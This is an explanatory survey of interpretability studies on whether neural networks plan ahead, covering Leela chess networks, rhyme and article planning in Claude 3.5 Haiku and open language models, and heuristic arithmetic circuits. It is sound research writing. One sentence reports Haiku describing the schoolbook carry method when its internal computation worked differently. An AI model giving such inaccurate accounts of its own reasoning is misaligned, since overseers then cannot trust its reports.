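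Within a type, however, the mechanism is fairly general. In a 11223 puzzle, the third and fourth moves land on the same square and the fifth lands elsewhere, which repeats the 112 pattern two moves later. Head L12H12 seems to carry information back from the fifth move's square, much as it does from the third move's square in a shorter puzzle. The same relationships between squares predicted how strongly patching affected the third, fifth and seventh moves. A network that had memorised each combination separately would not need to reuse the head in this way.

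Cruz found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth. A probe could predict that move's landing square with low accuracy, though better than from an untrained network. He acknowledges that his methods can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

He also tested whether the network considers more than one line of play. In 609 puzzles, Leela split its probability about equally between two first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. For example, if White could start a mating attack with either the knight or the bishop, damaging what the network stores about the knight's later move would make it favour starting with the bishop.

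Part of this effect is automatic. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the total for the others. The location of the damage is more informative, because for both lines the score of the first move depended on information stored at the landing square of a move two turns later. This resembles a comparison of two futures, but competing patterns could also produce it if each pattern depends on its own later square being available.

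Jenner described a small unpublished test to Filan that points in the same direction. In a few positions where either of two moves started a mating attack, interfering with one left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both made it fall sharply. The estimate seemed to reflect that either attack would be enough. Jenner and colleagues never found a way to run this test on a large set of puzzles, so the evidence is only suggestive.

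### Solutions that the final layer discards

Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, the network doesn't always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the moves the network would choose at each layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the output stage, which produced a full set of move probabilities for each layer.

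The network's preferred move often changes several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle that it solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice leads at layer 6 with 27%. By layer 9, a queen check that simply loses the queen leads with 49%. A rook move leads at layer 12 with 52%, and the sacrifice finishes at 88%. In between, the network seems to apply familiar rules of thumb, such as "captures are good" and "checks are good", and then correct the result.

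The network's later layers sometimes replace the right move with a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles". The network solved 23,601 other puzzles that passed the same filters. In the forgotten puzzles, the right move was usually forceful. It was a check in 77% of them, while the network chose a quiet move instead in 68%. A sacrifice was involved in 87% of the solutions, and nearly half ended in checkmate.

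The network's favourite move changes across its fifteen layers, so some right answers could appear in the middle layers by chance. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments, this time on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an outsized effect. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The look-ahead mechanism was therefore still working in these positions, although the effects were somewhat smaller.

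In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still has the right answer after the attention part of the final layer, so the final MLP is responsible for the error in most of them. To find out what changes, Sandmann and colleagues scored moves by their effects on king safety and threats, using formulas from an older chess engine. The middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

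They then steered the network at the second-to-last layer, pushing its activations in a direction that reduces the weight given to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped far less.

The steering result alone would not prove that caution had suppressed a solution, because puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks much more often than ordinary positions do, so a general push towards aggression should improve the score. Indeed, with the same steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles whose solution had not been its top choice at any layer. The case for an override is stronger because the steering result agrees with the intermediate move choices and with the evidence that look-ahead was still working.

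The training target does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. Leela was trained to imitate a search and was never trained to solve puzzles, but Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it put an average of 93.1% of its tries on the right move. The right move received the most tries in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have been trained to play the solution. They probably never occurred, and a preference that was useful in other positions carried over to these.

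That preference does seem useful. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without its final layer 1670. Evidence from a newer Leela network also suggests that getting better at puzzles can make a network worse at winning games. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned this network in several ways, and training on puzzles alone improved its puzzle solving the most but lowered its rating in games by about 260 points. Before fine-tuning, when the network failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice in 71% of cases.

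Forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela networks, although Sandmann and colleagues ran their steering and look-ahead experiments on only one network. The puzzles show that finding a look-ahead mechanism in a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. This fits shard theory, in which several influences shape a decision, better than the view that a single planner settles everything. But the preference for safe play appears to operate across a wide range of positions, so it is not an especially good example of a narrowly context-bound shard.

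The forgotten puzzles also reveal a limit to any search inside the network. If someone plays the right move and runs the network again, its value head rates the new position above the one after the network's own choice in 97% of these puzzles. A very simple external program could use this by trying both moves and comparing the estimates. In its single pass, the network either had no such comparison available or did not choose its move on that basis.

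### Separate pathways and a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced how BT4, a newer Leela network, arrives at particular moves. They trained simplified substitutes for each attention and MLP part, which break the computation into many features. Some features correspond to simple facts, such as an enemy knight on a square, and others to tactical ideas, such as a square from which the queen could give checkmate. Removing features one at a time showed which ones raised or lowered the probability of a move.

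For each position, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for the network's first-choice move with those for its second. The two sets shared an average of only 7.05% of their combined features, and 1.63% when the network had a clear favourite. Random sets would share 0.17%. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by less than 2%.

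BT4 therefore evaluates its leading candidates largely in parallel. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, rival routes suppress each other while they are still growing. Most of the competition in BT4 seems to happen at the end, when the moves' scores are compared. A transformer that follows several lines of play at once could work this way, but so could a collection of separate rules that each score their own kind of move.

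One position shows that these computations are sophisticated but can fail. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A white bishop on d3 supports the queen, and the black rook on f7 can't defend h7 because another piece blocks it. BT4 gives the checkmate 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture.

The network's choice of move does depend on the pieces that make the checkmate work. Lin and colleagues found a feature that marks squares the enemy rook defends. When they copied its activation to h7, as if the rook could recapture there, the probability of the queen move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Strengthening an intervention against the features that carry the bishop's support to h7 reduced the move's probability to 0.7%.

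But White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, also affected the network's choice. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the probability of the queen move jumped to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board and removing only the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect. The researchers traced the problem to defensive features that made BT4 put too much weight on threats to White's king and queen, even though checkmate would end the game before those threats mattered.

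Even a one-move search would have detected that. Lin and colleagues chose this single position for close study, so it doesn't show how often BT4 makes such mistakes. It shows that the network can represent the tactical facts behind a checkmate and still treat the checkmate as one factor among several.

### Which tests Leela passes

Leela passes test 1 in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, where a probe can read the third move before the network has made the first. The result on test 2 is also fairly strong, since damaging the information at the future move's square, or blocking the connection that carries it, changes the present choice. It is still unclear whether that information represents a future move or a condition in a long pattern. The heads that track what a piece could do from its new square and the reuse of L12H12 for later moves both suggest that it represents a future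 move. "Look-ahead" is a reasonable description as long as it doesn't imply careful calculation.

The evidence on test 3 is suggestive but incomplete. The network processes several candidates in parallel, and damaging the continuation of one line shifts the choice towards another. But nobody has shown that it works out the result of each line and chooses between the results. The evidence for the Sokoban agent is stronger, because changing how it represented an obstacle changed its choice of route.

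Test 4 gives a mixed result. The same head works in many positions and at different distances into the future, but its importance depends heavily on where the pieces land and on whether the line ends in mate. This matches the prediction for context-bound influences, although the contexts are broad. Hubinger's group was right that a strong chess network would learn to look ahead, but the look-ahead researchers have found is much patchier than the heuristic-guided tree search the group had in mind.

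No one has run test 5 on Leela, and there is little reason to expect Leela to pass. Jenner thinks any search inside the network would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. He also thinks it quite unlikely that the network has a place where one could insert a different goal, or that it explicitly represents the goal of winning.

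## Inside language models: rhymes and other words chosen in advance

Leela was trained to imitate a search, which favored looking ahead more than most training does. A language model learns mostly from ordinary text, and its basic training scores one token at a time, so it might write well without choosing any words in advance. This is risky in rhyming verse, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and also make sense after the words before it. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the end may find that no word does both. Rhymes are also convenient to study, because researchers know roughly where the constrained word will fall and which words would fit.

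### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, with the sound of "grab it" and the topic of carrots together favouring "rabbit" only when the last word was due.

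To trace the computation, they trained a readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, similar to the ones for the chess network BT4. It has 30 million features. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how features raise or lower one another's activity on a single prompt. The important features for "rabbit" were active at the newline token, the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model wrote any of the second line.

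The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in Haiku itself. At each token in turn, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. When they suppressed just the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it, so that the line called hunger a powerful habit instead of comparing it to a starving rabbit. A separate graph for the word "like" showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. The planned final word therefore influenced the choice of earlier words, as test 2 requires.

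They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the version with "green" ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added target overrode the rhyme, but Haiku still wrote a sensible line leading to it.

This is strong evidence for particular poems, but how typical they are is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The substitute may have lacked the right features for the others, or Haiku may not always choose a word in advance. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The graphs also take the model's attention weights as given,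 so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head moved it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model and the substitute are both proprietary. Other researchers have therefore studied open models, and their conclusions range from universal planning to no planning at all.

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a much simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ick" and "-ain". To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged its activations at one token over 85 lines from each family and took the difference:

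$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ick}}).$$

They then added $s$ at the same token in a new line. For example, after a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards "-ain" changed the end of the line to "sun and rain".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the natural one, and only the two models weakest at rhyming fell well short. Maar and colleagues concluded that implicit planning (planning inside the activations) is a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

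The changed rhyme is weak support for this by itself. The second line has to rhyme with "brick", so steering at that word may make the model process the first line as if it had ended in a word like "pain". A model that chose its rhyme only when the rhyme was due would then use the altered word and also produce "rain". The words before the rhyme are more informative. "Sun and" leads naturally to "rain", and a model that had not yet chosen a rhyme would have no reason to write "sun and" instead of "every".

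To measure this effect, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match. If it still produces a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, the rest of the second line must make that family more likely. All the models did this, and the results were similar for steered and ordinary lines. Part of the effect could come from topic, since lines that end in "-ight" are often about light and night. The test also doesn't show whether a model prepared for the rhyme from the start of the line or only in the last few words.

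A second task used questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the end of the question changed both the answer and the article before it. This again happened in all 23 models, so the effect is not limited to poetry.

### Making room for the word

Hanna and Ameisen call the two parts of their criterion forward planning and backward planning. Forward planning is a representation's effect on the later word, and backward planning is its effect on the preceding words that allow the later word to fit.

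Researchers tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on short prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose between "a" and "an". All the models did well when the answer was "a", which is much more common in English. On examples that needed "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the mid-sized models did gradually better, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

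The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they could find the answer. Another task was to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they wrote "are" instead of "is" before the 1.

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely on examples that a model had got wrong. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too, so they seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. These models had far fewer such features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

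Hanna and Ameisen also ruled out two simpler explanations. One is that the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. But the effect was much weaker when the researchers boosted those features and held all the others fixed. The other is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. But the same kind of agreement appears in "is 1 dog left", which the model is unlikely to treat as a single word.

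Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed with about 60% of them. It usually wrote most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that represent the approaching end of a line made it attend back to the last word of the first line and copy the rhyming sound. After a first line ending in "stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". "Laid" is slightly ungrammatical there, as one might expect if the model chose the rhyme late.

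They then changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, which satisfies the definition of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, and had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the earlier words of the altered line to fit the new rhyme, it should have completed that line better than the original. It did about equally well with both.

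Larger models showed some signs of preparing short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active a few words before the word appeared and seemed to prepare the phrase "in the night". Activating such features in short stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase around the chosen word. But few outputs were coherent and included both the word and surrounding text adapted to it.

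These results conflict with Maar's less than the two conclusions suggest. Maar tested whether a line favours its own rhyme family more than chance, with no first line present. That test can detect a slight preference, or preparation that starts a word or two before the end. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the altered words help when the model is already being pushed towards the new rhyme, so their test could easily miss a slight preference. Together, the results suggest that small open models often adjust a few words to suit a rhyme, but rarely build a line around it as Haiku did with the rabbit.

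### A rhyme that is readable but unused

The line break is a better place to look for something chosen in advance than the last word before it. A representation of "brick" at the word "brick" is just part of reading the prompt, but a model that stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it from there has prepared something for later. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested for this in 14 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

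They first trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from activations at the end of the first. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets they did far better, and as models got larger, probes at the line break became increasingly accurate compared with probes at the first token of the new line. In Gemma 3, this difference in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The smaller Qwen and Llama models showed no clear difference, but the largest model in each family did.

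Ma and Rui then used activation patching. For example, they copied activations from a prompt ending in "fear" into a run on a prompt ending in "fright". If the model then ended its line with a word like "appear" instead of "night", the copied activations carried the rhyme it used.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
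| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

These figures come from patching every layer at once. In the other ten models, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Thirteen of the 14 models therefore hardly used the information at the line break, even though a probe could clearly detect it in several of them. Instead, they continued to use the last word of the first line.

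Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, used the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, but its influence dropped sharply around layer 30. The line break then became more influential, with its effect reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme in 57% of cases, while patching random heads had no effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between this model and the others is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

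Maar and colleagues had reached a similar result by steering. Steering at the last word affected all their models, but its effect at the line break was pronounced only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

Even Gemma 3 27B may be doing less than Haiku. Its five heads move information about a rhyme, which could be just a sound copied forward one or two tokens. In Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey's group found features for particular words at the line break, and these words shaped the grammar of the next line.

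### A replication that lost the line break

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Haiku experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using openly available features of the same type. In one poem, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth stopped just before its rhyming word. Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and added one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the change was made at the final token, which raised it to 0.457. The April 2026 version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Haiku finding that the intervention worked at only one position.

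In July, Jacopin added a correction saying that in these models the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, whereas in Haiku it worked at the line break, several words earlier. Pushing a model towards "around" just as it chooses a word can work even if the model does not look ahead.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, then tested the idea more fairly by ending the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole last line. The experiment covered three models and 8,640 sampled lines. Adding "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but had no lasting effect on the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word and still ends with the original rhyme.

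Jacopin's method looked for features that directly promote a word, and these might not be the ones that store a target for later. Lindsey's group had worked backwards from a finished line, which is more likely to find stored targets. Jacopin therefore also patched the line break in Gemma 2 2B without using features, copying its entire state at every layer from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for other small models. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Haiku result, since Haiku is probably far larger.

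Nainani and colleagues gave the original carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria for planning. Features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion, as in "had to", combined only at the last word to produce "habit". Lindsey's group had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

The same small model did better on programming. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short tasks that the model had solved, and classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, leaving 36 unclassified. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which is numbered 1 in Python. Features for the "1" were already active when the model wrote a comma earlier in the command. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket without specifying how to sort, and the program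 failed.

Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to find the $n$-th tetrahedral number, given by $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and features for the final "2" seemed to matter as early as the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions presumably named the tetrahedral number after "find", and this kind of model can't attend to later words, so it would have had no information at that point about which formula it needed. Suppressing the features there may have disrupted the model in some other way.

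### Readable, steerable or relied on

Most of the disagreement disappears once the claims are separated.

| Claim about a couplet | Where it held |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the coming rhyme better at the line break than one token later | Gemma 3 at every size; only the largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models |
| Steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | All 23 models tested |
| Steering at the line break changes the rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B; not three smaller models |
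| The model uses the rhyme information already stored at the line break | Gemma 3 27B; not the 13 others in the same study, nor Gemma 2 2B |
| The target changes the words that lead up to it | Clearly in some of Haiku's poems; slightly in all 23 models tested; little sign of it in Qwen 3 |

Information that can be read from a model's activations at the line break may be a by-product. A model that attends to the last word of the first line while processing the line break will leave traces of that word there, whether or not anything later uses them. Steering shows that the network can respond to a signal, but the signal may be stronger than any the network normally produces. The same setting may also steer some models more strongly than others. When Jacopin repeated Maar's procedure, the unscaled steering vector had a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Patching avoids this problem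 because it uses activations that the model produced on a similar input. It is therefore the best evidence of what a model relies on at a given position, but patching the final rhyme doesn't show whether the model chose the earlier words to fit it.

So "universal planning" overstates what the open models do. They all carry the rhyming sound forward in some way, usually by attending to the earlier word that has it. Few store it at a separate position before they start the line, and the best evidence that a specific word shapes a whole line still comes from Haiku.

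### Answers the model did not choose

Haiku represented two endings at once, which raises the question of whether language models compare futures. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for unused alternatives in small transformers that they trained themselves. Instead of probing for a particular fact, they compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. This quantity is the mutual information,

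$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are unrelated, it is zero. If each has two equally likely values and they always match, it is one bit (with logarithms to base 2).

The researchers first measured how much information the model's processing of the prompt contained about its internal state at each later token. This information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens when the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed high when it had to write a path through a graph. On short paths, the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal, like the path-finding networks that learned to climb a tree.

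To look for alternatives, they built graphs with two correct paths and one decoy that shared no nodes with them. Using only cases where the model wrote a correct path, they tested whether its processing of the prompt also contained information about the other correct path. On short paths, it contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45, and the model found a correct path 60% of the time. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio on long paths to 1.82 but lowered it on short ones to 6.29.

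The unused path was therefore still encoded, but the model may not have compared it with the path it wrote. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible reasons why an unused option is readable. The activations may describe how the environment is connected, the model may have computed what each option leads to, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the option by itself. In these graphs, a record of which nodes connect to the goal would carry information about both correct paths. The task also didn't require comparing them, since either one was a right answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the alternatives, so their result doesn't show which explanation is right.

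### Is a target word a search?

In both cases the model looks ahead, choosing "an" to fit "accountant" and "like" to fit "rabbit". It is also searching only if it compares candidates.

Haiku comes closest to this with "rabbit" and "habit". Both are active at the line break, and suppressing one makes Haiku end the line with the other. But two associations with different strengths would produce the same result. Haiku could favor "rabbit" because the first line mentions a carrot, without evaluating the lines that could lead to each word. A better test would keep the first line the same but make it harder to complete a line ending in "rabbit", for instance by forbidding the words that would normally lead up to it. If Haiku then switched to "habit" before starting the line, its choice would have depended on how well it could complete the line. None of these studies ran this test.

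Nainani and colleagues studied the untuned version of Gemma 2 2B on the tetrahedral-number task and found features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. The model wrote the wrong formula, but gave the right one when they suppressed the minus-sign features. Again, two possible continuations competed, but there was no sign that the model had worked out which program would pass the tests.

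The strongest argument for something like a search is that Haiku's target can be changed. The "green" feature came from a different poem and did not rhyme, but it still redirected whole lines. This resembles Wentworth's general search on a very small scale, where every problem has the form "write a line that ends in this word". However, Haiku may solve these problems in quite a simple way. Language models are trained on text in which certain phrases tend to come before "green" or "rabbit", so a target word could directly make those phrases more likely. Haiku would then be using a large set of heuristics with a changeable input, without trying out different lines.

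Researchers have found little evidence that one mechanism handles several tasks. Maar and colleagues traced rhyming in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, which accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in the four couplets they analysed. These heads contributed little when the model chose an article to suit its answer, and a different head seemed important for that task. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen 3 models could choose "an" to fit the upcoming word "accountant" without preparing a line for its rhyme. They found weaker evidence of such preparation for the Spanish articles "el" and "la". They conclude that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal, starting with those that reduce training error most, rather than through a unified mechanism.

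Jacopin likewise found that none of the attention heads that recurred across rhyming prompts in Llama 3.2 1B were among the ten most important heads for recalling facts. This is weaker evidence, because recalling a fact need not involve planning, and the rhyme heads came from just four prompts.

These findings fit the prediction for context-bound influences on test 4. But the same few heads serve many different rhymes, so each context can be fairly broad. The circuits also share a pattern in which features for a future word activate other features that prepare for it. A general planner could produce these findings if the researchers had examined only its outer parts, but nobody has found a shared part behind the circuits. On test 5, there is no evidence of a mechanism that takes a rhyme as its goal in one case and something different, such as a working program, in another.

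### Does it grow with scale?

Larger models do better on most of these measures: they are more likely to write "an" before "accountant", to rhyme, and to make the rhyme readable at the line break. But size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B responds to steering there, while patching the line break in Llama 3.1 70B does almost nothing. The trend isn't always smooth within a family either. At the final token, Jacopin found stronger steering effects in Qwen 3 0.6B than in Qwen 3 1.7B, though all were tiny.

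Look-ahead may appear late because it is demanding. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model has to learn to represent the future word and also, separately for each kind of context, how to prepare for it. A model will probably exhaust simpler ways of improving first. *LightMTP* (2026) offers some evidence that look-ahead is demanding. It trained models to anticipate more distant tokens and found that, at the scale tested, further gains in anticipation eventually made them worse at predicting the next token.

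Standard training also reduces the pressure to look ahead, as it did on star graphs, because it supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own outputs, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest could favour planning. Some results hint that later training matters. Maar's measures were generally higher in models tuned to follow instructions than in their untuned versions. In the programming study, the untuned Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 tasks that the tuned version had improvised but only 7 of the 13 it had planned. But the researchers had selected tasks that the tuned version solved, which puts the untuned one at a disadvantage.

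The open models in these experiments are much weaker than current frontier models and have had far less reinforcement learning, so their limits are a poor guide to what the best models can do. The most recent evidence from a stronger model uses a method from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*. One language model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from that description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Anthropic applied the method to the line break in the carrot couplet. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion* reports that the descriptions showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end the couplet with "rabbit".

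That is a readable target in a model much newer than Haiku, but a written description has the same weakness as a powerful probe. The model that writes it is good at completing verse, so if the activation encodes only the idea of a carrot and the sound of "grab it", the describing model could infer "rabbit" rather than read it from the activation.

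## Competences that turned out to be collections of narrow rules

Addition is a good test of the heuristic view because a short general method exists: add the last digits, carry a one if necessary, and move left. A language model that gives its answer in a single token can't write those steps out, but it could do something equivalent across its dozens of layers. If training strongly favours compact general procedures, we might expect the model to learn one for addition.

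### Many small pushes towards one answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a general arithmetic procedure in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 – 68 =", with numbers small enough that each operand and answer was a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

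Many individual neurons in those layers follow simple patterns. One is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when both operands are odd, or when one operand is within a certain range.

To see how such neurons could add 47 and 38, suppose that four are active and that each gives one point to every answer it favours.

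| What the neuron responds to | Answers it raises |
|---|---|
| Both numbers are between 30 and 50 | 60 to 100 |
| The sum is between 80 and 90 | 80 to 90 |
| One number is odd and the other even | Odd numbers |
| The last digits are 7 and 8 | Numbers ending in 5 |

Only 85 gets all four points. Other numbers, such as 75, 87 and 95, get at most three. Without the last-digit neuron, 81, 83, 85, 87 and 89 would tie.

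The real models use far more neurons, but still a small share of the total. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get most answers right. When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia, ablating 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules matched the problem, brought accuracy close to zero. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons lowered accuracy much less.

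This is strong evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the rules describe them fully. Nikankin and colleagues derived the rules from the neurons, and they counted a match when the problems that most activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the problems a rule covers. They could classify 91% of the important neurons this way. A shortage of rules does not explain the model's mistakes, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the problems it got right. The matching neurons on the problems it got wrong did, however, contribute slightly less to the correct answer.

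### A rough sum and a last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found a tidier arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. In parallel, a feature that works like an entry in an addition table responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

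This method gets the right answer without an explicit carry. If the estimate is off by less than five, the true sum is the closest number to it with the right last digit. When asked how it got 95, Haiku instead described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1.

The 6-plus-9 feature computes something very narrow, but Haiku uses it in many contexts, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. So a narrow rule need not be context-bound in the way shard theory describes.

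### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Nikankin's group, partly from the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its position on a line and on four circles, which together form a kind of helix. Nine quantities describe it: $a$ itself, and

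$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100.$$

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, or five units, so the last digit is 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, or 95 units.

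To test this causally, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activation for one number in a prompt with their nine-part reconstruction of its activation for another number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the entire activation. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. They found that MLP layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

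Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that performs the rotation, but they suspect that the models use identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and they allow that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

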